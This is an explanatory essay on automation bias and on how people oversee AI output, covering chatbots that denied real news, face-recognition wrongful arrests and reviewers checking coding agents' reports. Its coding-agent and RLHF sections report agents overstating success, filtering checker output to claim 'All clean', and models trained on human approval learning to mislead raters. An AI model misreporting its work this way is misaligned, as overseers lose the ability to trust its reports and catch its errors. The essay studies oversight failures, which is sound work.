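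People are easier to argue out of believing a news event from the same morning than out of knowing what year it is, because most know of the event only through reports that might be wrong. On 3 January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, WIRED reporters asked several chatbots about it. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes the replies. The free version of ChatGPT denied the capture and suggested that sensational headlines and social media misinformation had caused the confusion. Perplexity, an AI search service, also rejected the premise of the question.

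Two days later, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center put the same question to ChatGPT, which searched the web and answered correctly. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026), Perplexity explained its error by saying that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and may have answered from old data, which no user could have seen. The article also warns that such replies may persuade people that someone has manipulated them. That is plausible, but the reporters already knew the answer, so their test did not measure how many ordinary users believed the denial.

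In *CoPilot giving repeated false information about US capture of Maduro*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Coleman (2026) says that Copilot was still calling the capture fake news in May. When Coleman gave it links and screenshots from the *New York Times* and the Defense Department, Copilot responded that the sites were not real. Coleman then asked whether someone had hacked it, and wrote that the exchange with Copilot "shook my confidence in it". The case resembles the tenant's problem with page 31, but it is one person's unconfirmed account.

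### Grok and the photographs from Gaza

In August 2025, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, where a photo of a severely malnourished girl came from. Grok answered that the child was Yemeni and the photo was from 2018, and many people repeated this false answer. According to The Sun Malaysia's *AI chatbot Grok misidentifies Gaza famine photo as Yemen*, the photo shows nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas in Gaza City on 2 August 2025. Omar al-Qattaa took it for the news agency AFP. When users challenged Grok's answer, it insisted that it relied on verified sources.

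Bangkok Post's *Grok image checks mislocate photos* (2025) reports that users widely shared Grok's mistaken answer about a picture posted by Aymeric Caron, a French lawmaker, and that some accused him of spreading disinformation. Grok made a similar mistake about an Associated Press photograph of a girl begging for food in Gaza. According to DW, Grok dated the picture to 10 August 2014, placed it near Sinjar mountain in Iraq, and added, "It's not from Gaza in 2025, despite recent misattributions." EBU Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch* describes a "flood of users" repeating this claim. Dirga (2025), in *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*, traced false posts about the picture back to Grok.

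These users did not necessarily trust Grok over their own eyes. A photograph of a hungry child rarely shows the country or the year, so the picture they shared with Grok could not settle the question. They needed the photographer's record, which most of them had probably never seen. Some had asked Grok because they wanted to check the picture, and may have thought they had done so. Others may have repeated the answer because it suited their politics, whether or not they believed it.

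The form of Grok's answer may have helped it spread. Grok denied the facts and instead supplied a date, a mountain and a fleeing Yazidi girl. It also explained in advance why other people would disagree, so anyone who then saw the correct caption could dismiss it as one of the "misattributions". The correction had to come from news agencies and fact-checkers who knew who had taken the picture and when.

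### Two arrests after face-recognition matches

In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking she had nothing to do with. Judge Levy's (2025) *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, issued in Woodruff's later lawsuit, describes how this happened.

The investigating officer, LaShauntia Oliver, had video of a woman returning the victim's stolen phone to a petrol station. An investigator ran a still from it through face-recognition software. The image was poor, and a hat hid the woman's forehead, eyebrows and hairline. The software returned 73 candidates. The investigator narrowed these down to Woodruff, though the record doesn't show how, and two colleagues approved the choice. People therefore chose Woodruff from a long list of resemblances, without the software ever confidently identifying her as the woman in the video.

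The next day, the victim picked an eight-year-old picture of Woodruff out of a photo line-up. The identification was weak confirmation of the face-recognition match, though it looked independent. As the American Civil Liberties Union argued to the court, a face-recognition search selects people who resemble the suspect, so a witness is likely to choose the same wrong person.

Oliver then wrote the request for an arrest warrant, and a police captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate approved it. Oliver had reviewed Woodruff's criminal record, which listed a tattoo on Woodruff's upper right arm. She had seen no tattoo in the video, but she left the tattoo out of the request. Levy ruled that the omission was not material, because the tattoo might have been small, faded or out of view. These facts do not establish whether Oliver overlooked the entry or noticed it and explained it away.

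When Oliver saw Woodruff at the detention centre, she realised at once that police had the wrong person, because Woodruff was eight months pregnant and the woman in the video was not. Oliver told her superior, who advised her to keep the questioning short and ask about an alibi. Oliver said she could not disregard a valid warrant. She couldn't reach the prosecutor, and when she told a magistrate about the mistake, he or she replied that only the prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the warrant. Woodruff spent ten hours in jail, according to Insurance Journal (2025), and the charges remained for almost three weeks. Two days after the arrest, Oliver applied for Woodruff's phone records in a request that mentioned neither the pregnancy nor the tattoo.

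Oliver immediately believed what she saw, but the police and courts kept acting on the match, an outcome that experiments on individuals can't produce. Making the evidence easier to see would have helped before the warrant but did little after it, because the person who saw the evidence lacked the authority to end the case.

In September 2023, the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, told police that its software had positively identified the truck driver Jason Killinger as a man it had barred for sleeping there, according to the *Complaint* filed on his behalf (Keyser-Cooper, 2026). Killinger showed valid identification (This Is Reno, 2026), but the officer, Richard Jager, still arrested him for trespassing, and police held him for about four hours. In body-camera footage quoted in Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability*, Jager considers whether Killinger might have a double,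 but calls the two men "strikingly similar" and cites the software's 100% match.

This looks more like discounting evidence than failing to check it. Jager compared the faces, but his impression that they were similar added little, because the software had flagged Killinger for that similarity. The identification document was more independent evidence. It could have been forged, but that possibility called for checking the document. Biometric Update reports that Jager said he had made arrests on such matches up to hundreds of times, following department policy, so the arrest was also an ordinary part of his job.

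Written requests can hide conflicting evidence from the people who are supposed to review it. Robert Dillon's lawsuit over another arrest makes an allegation similar to Woodruff's. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that the warrant application left out licence-plate data placing his vehicles outside the county, and physical features that differed from the suspect's. If that is true, the magistrate could not weigh the match against this evidence.

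Detroit has since barred officers from seeking a warrant based only on a face-recognition lead and a line-up. Levy dismissed Woodruff's suit without deciding whether the technology had undermined the grounds for her arrest, because Woodruff's side declined to make that argument. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let a man's wrongful-arrest suit proceed, ruling that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an AI's uncorroborated conclusion. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) notes that the police department's policy already treated matches only as leads, so if the allegations are right, the written rule did not prevent the arrest.

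### Missile crews that made opposite mistakes

The report on automation bias by Kahn and colleagues compares two air-defence systems that work similarly. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot system twice misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in a mode that required a human decision, and an operator confirmed an attack on a misidentified target.

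The Army preferred to run Patriot automatically because missiles leave little time to think, critics said that its training relied on rote drills, and the system had performed well in the 1991 Gulf War. All three encouraged operators to accept the system's identifications. Operators may have had little usable evidence against those identifications in the seconds available, so their confirmations don't show that they saw a friendly aircraft on the display and believed the computer instead. After the deaths, the Defense Science Board reviewed the incidents and criticised the displays, software and operating procedures.

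The Navy trained crews of its similar Aegis system to rely more on their own judgment. In 1988, Aegis correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a climbing civilian aircraft. The crew of the USS *Vincennes*, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military aircraft and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people. The crew apparently never took in what the system was showing, so their error seems closer to "looking but not seeing" than to a deliberate decision to disbelieve the system. Still, the case is a reason not to treat scepticism as a complete remedy.

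### Why incidents can't give a rate

A confirmed incident proves that a failure can happen, and a good record of it can show which steps allowed it. Estimating how often the failure happens also requires data on unreported cases, which differ systematically from the public ones.

People mostly publish the false chatbot denials that they resisted. A user who believes Bing about the year has no reason to post a screenshot. Suppose people resist 700 out of 1,000 false denials and post 2% of those, producing 14 screenshots. If they resisted only 100 but posted 14% of those, there would still be 14 screenshots. The number of published screenshots therefore can't show whether people usually resist or usually give way. Absurd errors are also overrepresented because, as Axios points out, people easily catch obvious hallucinations but miss plausible ones. The Gaza photographs are a partial exception,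 because people repeated the error in public, where fact-checkers could find it.

Wrongful arrests have the opposite bias, because they involve a bad match that someone accepted, and the news rarely covers cases in which an officer compares the two faces and rejects the match. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* refers to more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, describes another lawsuit, by a woman who spent six months in jail. We can't tell from the number of arrests how often officers defer to the technology without also knowing how many searches police ran and how many bad matches they rejected.

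Some accepted errors are also left out of the count. According to a report listed in the AI Incident Database, a Reno detective concluded that Jager had jailed the wrong man, and testified that she was then ordered not to write this up. Even when people dispute an error, it can take a long time to correct. In the British Post Office scandal, officials trusted faulty records from accounting software over substantial contrary evidence, and 736 people who ran local branches were wrongly prosecuted. Kahn and her co-authors include this case although the software was not AI.

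An audit could provide better evidence than a collection of lawsuits. *Williams v. City of Detroit* (Acker and O'Hara, 2024) describes a 2024 settlement of an earlier wrongful-arrest case. The settlement requires Detroit to audit every case since February 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. The audit would supply the total number of these warrants in one city, which is needed to calculate an error rate, but it would not count the matches that officers rejected before seeking a warrant.

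Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how often chatbot users accept false denials in everyday use. Axios cites a March 2026 paper which found that service workers neglected to validate AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. That suggests a reason for failing to check but gives no rate. An AI company could sample conversations about uploaded files, have reviewers compare the answers with the files, and count how often users objected to a false denial. But if a user stopped replying, the reviewers couldn't tell whether they had believed the denial or rejected it without saying so.

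## Consequences for people who check AI work

An *overseer* is a person whose job is to check an AI's output, such as a reviewer, rater or operator. The AI usually gives the overseer both the work and a report on it. For example, a coding agent, an AI system that edits and runs software on its own, fixes a bug and reports "all tests pass", but one line near the end of the 2,000-line test log records a failure. The overseer can open the log at any time, but reading it takes several minutes, while reading the report takes seconds. The overseer also has more reports to check, most of which will be accurate.

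### How often coding agents misreport their work

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the agents' own records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports, and three or more in 13%. Many of these claims were minor. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* looked for severe cases in 8,600 real sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2%.

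Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, and only 6% misreported the result of a check, as a false "all tests pass" would. One agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line with the number of files checked (236) and fixes applied (none), then reported "All clean". The line showed only that the check had run, and a later check found an error. Another agent reported "Done" after passing 225 tests, but it had sent the finished code to the wrong place, and an overseer who read the test log would not have discovered this.

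A truthful report of passing tests can also be poor evidence that the software works. *FeatureArc* (2026) tests agents on software features that change in stages. When a stage ended with the agent's own tests passing, the software also passed a hidden set of tests only 52.7% of the time.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions up to April 2026. Agents had misreported their own work in 23% of the episodes in which developers objected to something an agent had done. These objections became rarer over time, but the share involving misreports grew. The growth was not statistically significant within either of the two types of coding tool they compared. When the conversation showed a problem being resolved, the agent had corrected itself without prompting only 3% of the time. These figures exclude misreports that no developer noticed.

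Newer models may be more honest. *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's documentation by the web agency Digital Applied, reports that Anthropic's June 2026 model wrote dishonest code summaries 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. These rates come from Anthropic's own test, so they can't be compared directly with rates from real sessions.

### Which errors get through

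Suppose an agent writes 1,000 reports, of which 20 misstate the test log, close to Transluce's rate for severe cases. Suppose also that the overseer opens one log in five, finds four of the 20 conflicts, and accepts the agent's account in one of those four, perhaps because the agent has explained the failure as a glitch. The overseer then catches three errors and lets 17 through, 16 because nobody opened the log and one because the overseer accepted the agent's account.

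The table compares several changes, assuming that a log takes six minutes to read.

| Change | Errors caught | Errors that pass | Hours spent reading logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| The overseer never gives way | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| The overseer opens twice as many logs | 6 | 14 | 40 |
| The agent misstates half as many logs | 1.5 | 8.5 | 20 |
| The overseer opens every log | 15 | 5 | 100 |
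| Software picks the logs to open | 13 | 7 | 4 |

Training the overseer to stand firm prevents only one error, because it affects only the conflicts that the overseer finds. Opening every log helps most but takes five times as long. Standing firm would prevent more errors than opening the remaining logs only if the overseer already opened more than 75% of all logs. Halving the agent's errors helps more than doubling the number of logs opened, although the overseer then catches fewer errors. So when the overseer catches fewer errors, the agent may have improved or the overseer may have stopped checking.

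The last row uses results from FaithDetector, a program by Yang and colleagues that compares each claim in a report with the agent's records. In their test, it flagged 87% of the unfaithful claims and about 2% of the faithful ones. If each of the 1,000 reports made one claim, it would flag about 17 of the 20 false claims and 22 of the 980 true ones. The overseer would open 39 logs instead of 200 and find four times as many conflicts.

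However, more than half of those 39 flags would be false alarms. In the researchers' test, 91% of the flags were correct because about a fifth of the claims were unfaithful. An overseer who learns that most flags are false may start to dismiss them, and the share of conflicts lost by giving way could then rise above a quarter.

### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

In the example, the log is easy to understand once someone opens it. Many claims take more judgment to check. Research on *scalable oversight* studies how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could question a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. This seemed to show that ordinary people could find a stronger system's mistakes by questioning it.

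Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts. On factual questions, people who ended up right had sent the model fewer messages on average (4.5) than people who ended up wrong (5.6), and those who sent none did best. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model. The researchers suggest that people often answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

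That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if nobody finds a mistake by checking. Suppose a model is right on 70 of 100 questions, and a person knows the answers to 20, including eight that the model gets wrong. Together they score 78. If a better model gets those eight right, the person adds nothing. The reanalysis doesn't prove that people worked this way, since hard questions would also produce both longer conversations and more errors. On a second task, about stories that participants didn't have time to read in full, the number of messages made no difference.

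The researchers then ran two experiments of their own, using two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The AI's answers were right 75% of the time. In the first experiment, 192 people each gave an initial answer to four questions, discussed them with GPT-3.5, and answered again. Half the participants first read arguments the model had written for both answers.

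In the main experiment, which gave people more time and better sources, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. They gave an initial probability for each answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using other AI tools, and gave a final probability. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. All participants knew that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

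| Who answered | Correct in the first experiment | Correct in the main experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 75% | 75% |
| People with the model | 69% | 74% |
| People with the model and extra help | 73% | 73% |
| People without the model | 55% (initial guesses) | 73% (after research, 10 people) |

Neither the two-sided arguments nor the research questions significantly improved overall accuracy. In the first experiment, people who didn't see the two-sided arguments did significantly worse than the model alone, and those who read the arguments were right more often when the model was wrong. The research questions in the main experiment brought no such benefit, and they slightly lowered accuracy among the first wave of participants. Experts judged that only 39% of the research questions written for GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

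The most worrying result for overseers is that participants were, on average, more confident in the AI's answer after researching it online, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers, but effective research should lower it. Because the AI was usually right, the general rise in confidence looked like an improvement when averaged across all answers.

Participants' comments suggest that their beliefs about the AI were partly responsible. When they found nothing against the AI's answer, many treated that as support for it. One, who could not follow the legal material, reported having "no choice but to lean towards" the AI's answer, since it was right more often than not. This reasoning is sensible for someone who has to choose an answer, but an overseer who uses it adds no information, because their approval is based only on the AI's average accuracy, which was already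 known.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The design can't isolate this cause, because misleading web pages could also raise confidence in wrong answers. Only a separate group of ten people did the research without seeing the AI's answer. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), an extended version of the paper, two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, while another two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answer may hold back good researchers and help weak ones, but ten people are too few to establish this.

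According to the paper, its findings may not apply when answers are easier to evaluate. A log line that records a failed test is far easier to evaluate than a point of evidence law. The findings are more relevant to the most common misreports in real sessions, such as a claim that a fix handles every case, which no single log line can refute.

### When ratings become rewards

When an overseer accepts a false report, the harm may extend beyond that report. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. If raters approve a false claim that "all tests pass", the training rewards it as it would a true one.

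In the invented example, 17 of 20 false reports pass. If approval is worth one point and an honest report of a failed test is worth nothing, a false report earns 0.85 points on average. The penalty for each false report caught would have to be nearly six points to make misreporting unprofitable. If the overseer opened every log, only five of 20 would pass, and a penalty of a third of a point would be enough. Giving credit for honest reports of failure would also weaken the incentive to misreport.

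*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early demonstration that RLHF can make a model's errors harder for people to catch. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about stories and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. They approved the models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often after the training than before, although the outputs were hardly more correct. In the two versions of the story task, approval of wrong answers rose from 41% to 65% and from 47% to 70%. In the programming task, some faulty programs passed all the tests that the evaluators wrote.

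Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with the training (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The software had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The model that assigned the rewards was not given the stories, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being true. When Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three training set-ups with full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original, it had stayed near 50%.

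The rerun is inconclusive because the critics did not repeat the human evaluations or correct the other two set-ups. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but they did not see the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell. The change of model or prompting therefore probably explains part of the difference. The critics still accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

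In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers say they withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long document. Read that way, the experiment is weak evidence about well-run training, but it fairly illustrates what can happen when whoever assigns the reward never checks the evidence. An overseer who approves reports without opening the logs is in the same position.

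AI judges can pass on the same problem. In Kenton and colleagues' *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), an AI judge questioned a stronger model that argued for the answer it had chosen. The judge was equally convinced whether that answer was right or wrong. When a second model argued for the opposite answer, the judge followed the first model less often, so the resulting training signal was less likely to reinforce the first model's errors. Yang and colleagues cite a more recent case, Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model trained to predict the output of software tools learned to add assurances of success. Its scores from an AI judge rose, but its predictions became no more accurate.

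### Several AI checkers that agree

An overseer with too many logs to read might ask several AI systems to check each report and trust it if they all agree. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three checkers misses 10% of false reports. If their errors are independent, all three will miss the same false report about once in 1,000. But if the failed test is missing from the log all three receive for 5% of false reports, they will all miss about one false report in 20, even if their other errors are independent.

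In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 crowd-workers predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether speed daters wanted to meet again. Participants made an initial prediction, read advice and reasons from one, three or five AIs, and then made a final prediction. Each AI was right 70% of the time.

Small panels of AIs made people more accurate than a single AI did, but larger panels brought no further gain. When the AIs strongly agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement left people confused. One dissenting checker could therefore be useful by prompting an overseer to open the log.

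The panel members were less independent than they looked. All of them were simple statistical models the researchers had built from the same 500 training cases, and GPT-4o had written all their explanations. Commercial AI systems may also share training data and weaknesses, so agreement among them does not amount to several independent confirmations. Participants had no evidence that could settle a question, so the experiment can't show whether they would have trusted a unanimous panel over a log in front of them.

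What checkers read probably matters more than how many there are. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) found that AI judges treat an agent's confident closing message as evidence that it finished the task. Three checkers that read the same misleading message could all repeat its error. Yang and colleagues compared FaithDetector with a simpler checker, running both on GPT-6 Astra with the same reports and records. FaithDetector, which had detailed instructions to compare each claim with the records, caught 87% of unfaithful claims, while the simpler checker caught 60%. Rerunning the tests would be an even more independent check, because the result doesn't depend on anything the agent wrote.

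### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, which the article describes as the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

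These rules were due to apply to uses such as hiring and credit scoring from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Most coding agents fall outside the high-risk categories, so the article would not protect the overseer with the test logs.

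Critics can reasonably object that knowing about automation bias does not make people check. Students whom Skitka taught about automation bias still followed 43% of the automated aid's contradicted instructions. In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants knew the AI was sometimes wrong and their only task was to check its answers, yet they became more confident in its errors. In the example of the 1,000 reports, a warning helps only if it makes the overseer open more logs or give way less often.

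Article 14 does require more than awareness in one case. At least two competent people must separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border control. The checks need to be separate because a second person adds protection only if they examine the evidence afresh instead of just approving the first person's conclusion. Two colleagues approved the choice of Porcha Woodruff's photograph in Detroit, and pairs of students in Skitka's simulator missed as many events as individuals did.

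### Trained experts with time and authority

Defenders of human oversight can reply that most of these experiments tested students, crowd-workers and freelancers. But the AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Trained experts with enough time and the power to reject the AI's work might catch far more errors.

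Findings on whether expertise protects people from wrong AI claims are mixed, but fairly encouraging when the expert is skilled at reading the evidence itself. More experienced radiologists resisted wrong AI labels better, although even the best group misread more than half of the mammograms with those labels. Airline pilots who were used to reliable warnings, however, shut down an engine because of a false alarm. Reading thousands of test logs probably helps a programmer resist a wrong AI report, but reading thousands of accurate agent reports may make a programmer more likely to believe a false one.

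In the second wave of the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, freelancers earned $15 for each correct answer and could research for longer than 20 minutes. Few took the extra time, and accuracy was about the same as in the first wave. The freelancers lacked expertise, however, and more time may not help people who can't interpret what they find, whereas a programmer can use an extra six minutes to read a log.

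Authority matters once someone has found an error. The Detroit detective who saw that police had arrested the wrong woman lacked the authority to end the case, while a reviewer who can block a software release can act on an error. But the officer in Reno had authority and still did not question the casino's match.

None of the experiments described here compared experts who had ample time and full authority with reviewers who lacked one of these advantages, while showing them AI reports that contradicted a readable log. A software company could run such a test by planting false reports among real ones and recording which logs its reviewers opened. It could also vary whether reviewers see the report or the log first, since people who read "all tests pass" before opening the log already know what they are expected to find. Google DeepMind has tried a related approach, giving raters evidence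 without a verdict.

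## Experiments on showing evidence instead of verdicts

An AI that checks facts usually presents its conclusion together with the evidence behind it. *Evidence-only assistance* shows search results and quotations but no reasoning, verdict or confidence score, and leaves the conclusion to the person. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested it at Google DeepMind against several displays that included more information.

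### Ten displays for one task

The researchers recruited raters online to judge whether individual sentences from an AI's answers were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from replies that Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had rated each sentence beforehand, and their majority answer counted as correct.

The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotations, explained what they implied for each claim, and gave a verdict. One group of raters worked unaided, eight groups saw different parts of the fact-checker's output, and a tenth group saw two full arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". Each group had about 72 raters, and each rater was in only one group.

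The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was lowest. Its verdict was right on only 60.5% of them.

| What raters saw | Correct overall | Correct where the AI's verdict was right | Correct where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no detectable change | no detectable change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
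| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Arguments for both sides | 64.9% | no detectable change | no detectable change |

(The 45% is an estimate from the other published figures.)

Showing raters only the evidence helped them when the AI's hidden verdict was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. No other display clearly did both. Showing reasoning and a verdict together helped most when the AI was right, but made raters much less accurate than people with no help when it was wrong. Showing a verdict with only a confidence score also caused overreliance. A verdict alone may have done so too, though that drop in accuracy could have been due to chance. Raters overrelied on the AI even though they had read several warnings that its information could mislead them.

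The benefit of the evidence display is less certain than the harm from the fuller ones. Raters who saw it did significantly better than unaided raters, but not significantly better than raters who saw most of the other displays. The researchers also compared nine displays with the same unaided group, and if none had any effect, the best of the nine would still produce a result this strong nearly one time in five. When they repeated three of the conditions with a bonus for accuracy, evidence-only raters again did better than unaided ones (72.4% against 68.9%), but the difference was not significant. The bonus did not reduce overreliance on the verdicts.

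An AI can find the right web page and then misread it. Hiding the AI's conclusion removes its misreading but keeps the page, which may be why raters did no worse on sentences the AI got wrong. But Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right, and they point out that some of the evidence behind wrong verdicts may have been sound. The results therefore can't show how raters would cope with misleading quotations.

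### Sending doubtful cases to people

The AI judged 87.7% of the full set of sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for a single rater, so asking people to check every sentence would have introduced more errors than it removed. The researchers kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and gave people the remaining sentences.

To measure confidence, the researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs, and took the share of the remaining runs that agreed with the most common verdict. On the 280 sentences at or below the confidence cut-off, the AI alone would have got about 169 right. A majority vote of unaided raters got about 200 right, which raised accuracy on the full set from 87.7% to 89.3%. In a separate round, a majority vote of raters with evidence-only assistance got about 237 right, which raised full-set accuracy to 91.3%.

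Some of that last gain probably came from practice, because the evidence round was open to people who had taken part before. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they measured the improvement on, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

This kind of routing would miss some false denials. If page 31 of the lease never reached the model, the model could wrongly report the clause as absent in all 50 runs, and the system would accept that answer with 100% confidence.

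### What changed with practice

Jain and colleagues later ran another round with the same pool of raters, who had more fact-checking experience by then. Unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the 280 doubtful sentences, it was 74.1%, slightly higher than less practised raters had achieved with evidence.

Evidence-only assistance no longer made a detectable difference. With a majority vote and the same routing, the combined system scored 90.5% with evidence and 90.3% without it. The fullest display, which included verdicts and confidence scores, now lowered overall accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The same display without confidence scores had no significant effect.

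With practice, raters may have learned to find the relevant evidence without the AI's help. If so, showing evidence should help someone who reads a lease once every few years more than someone who reviews contracts for a living. A professional reviewer may gain little from the quotations and still become less accurate when shown the AI's verdict.

### Explanations compared with passages

An older experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), found a similar trade-off. It asked 80 crowd-workers to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. One group got no help. The others got ten passages from Wikipedia, an explanation by GPT-3.5, explanations for both sides, or the passages with a single explanation. The single explanations gave the right answer for 78% of the claims.

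| What participants saw | Correct where the single explanation was right | Correct where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people judged 73% of claims correctly with passages and 74% with explanations, but they took two and a half minutes per claim with passages and one minute with an explanation. Explanations for both sides reduced overreliance, but they also lowered accuracy on claims where the single explanation was right. Some participants chose whichever side sounded more convincing, and the model could invent a convincing case for a false claim.

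When the AI's explanation was wrong, people who saw it next to the passages got 43% right, so adding the passages did not restore the 54% accuracy of people who saw passages alone. People who saw both took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they were probably reading the passages rather than skipping to the AI's answer. The results fit discounting or inattentive reading better than a failure to check, but with 16 people in each group, the difference in accuracy could be chance.

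These figures also suggest how accurate an AI must be for its verdicts to be worth showing. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, explanations would give higher average accuracy than passages if the AI were right on more than about 70% of claims. In the DeepMind study, adding reasoning and verdicts to the evidence would improve average accuracy if the AI were right on more than about 74% of sentences. Evidence alone did best on the doubtful sentences because the AI was right on only 60.5% of them.

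So if an AI is right 95% of the time, showing its explanation would probably raise people's average accuracy. But someone who always copied that AI's answer would score 95%, which is higher than people scored with any of these displays. The main reason to have a person check the AI is to catch the 5% of answers it gets wrong, and showing passages worked better for that than showing explanations.

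### Evidence in the same window

Showing evidence doesn't help people who never look at it, and in earlier studies only 10% to 28% of people opened the links an AI provided. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, made the evidence easier to open. Their 208 participants each saw eight claims, along with an AI's verdict on each and its level of certainty, and could open two documents per claim using buttons on the same screen. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any.

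Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. They used 73% of its correct verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones, so they could partly tell which to accept. Adding a written explanation to the verdict made no significant difference to this. But every group had the documents, so the study can't show how much the documents reduced overreliance. Participants also knew they were there to assess an AI's claims, and had up to five minutes for each.

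Participants were less likely to open every document when the AI explained its certainty or its verdict (55% to 57%) than when it gave no explanation (83%). Some may have learned enough from the explanation, which referred to specific parts of the evidence. But a misleading explanation could discourage people from reading in the same way.

In pilot sessions with only five people, Warren and colleagues first asked whether each claim was true. Participants concentrated on the documents and often ignored the AI's verdict. The researchers wanted to study reactions to the AI, so they changed the question to whether to use its verdict. The sessions suggest that a designer who wants people to read the lease could first ask what page 31 says, then ask whether the assistant is right.

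### Citations that nobody opens

A citation can make an answer more persuasive even if nobody reads the source. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 people in the United States answers to nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines. People trusted AI answers more, and were more willing to share them, when the answers came with references. Invalid references, including broken and invented ones, had the same effect as valid ones.

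The experiment recorded what people said about the answers but didn't test whether they could tell true ones from false ones. Still, the result suggests that few participants opened the links. Similarly, a fabricated "see section 14.2" could make an AI's denial about a lease more convincing to a tenant who doesn't check that section.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) report that sources reduced people's overreliance on incorrect answers and increased their appropriate reliance on correct ones. According to Warren and colleagues, Kim's team had vetted the sources for quality, and participants clicked on them only 22% to 28% of the time. Kim and colleagues presume that junk sources or broken links would not help.

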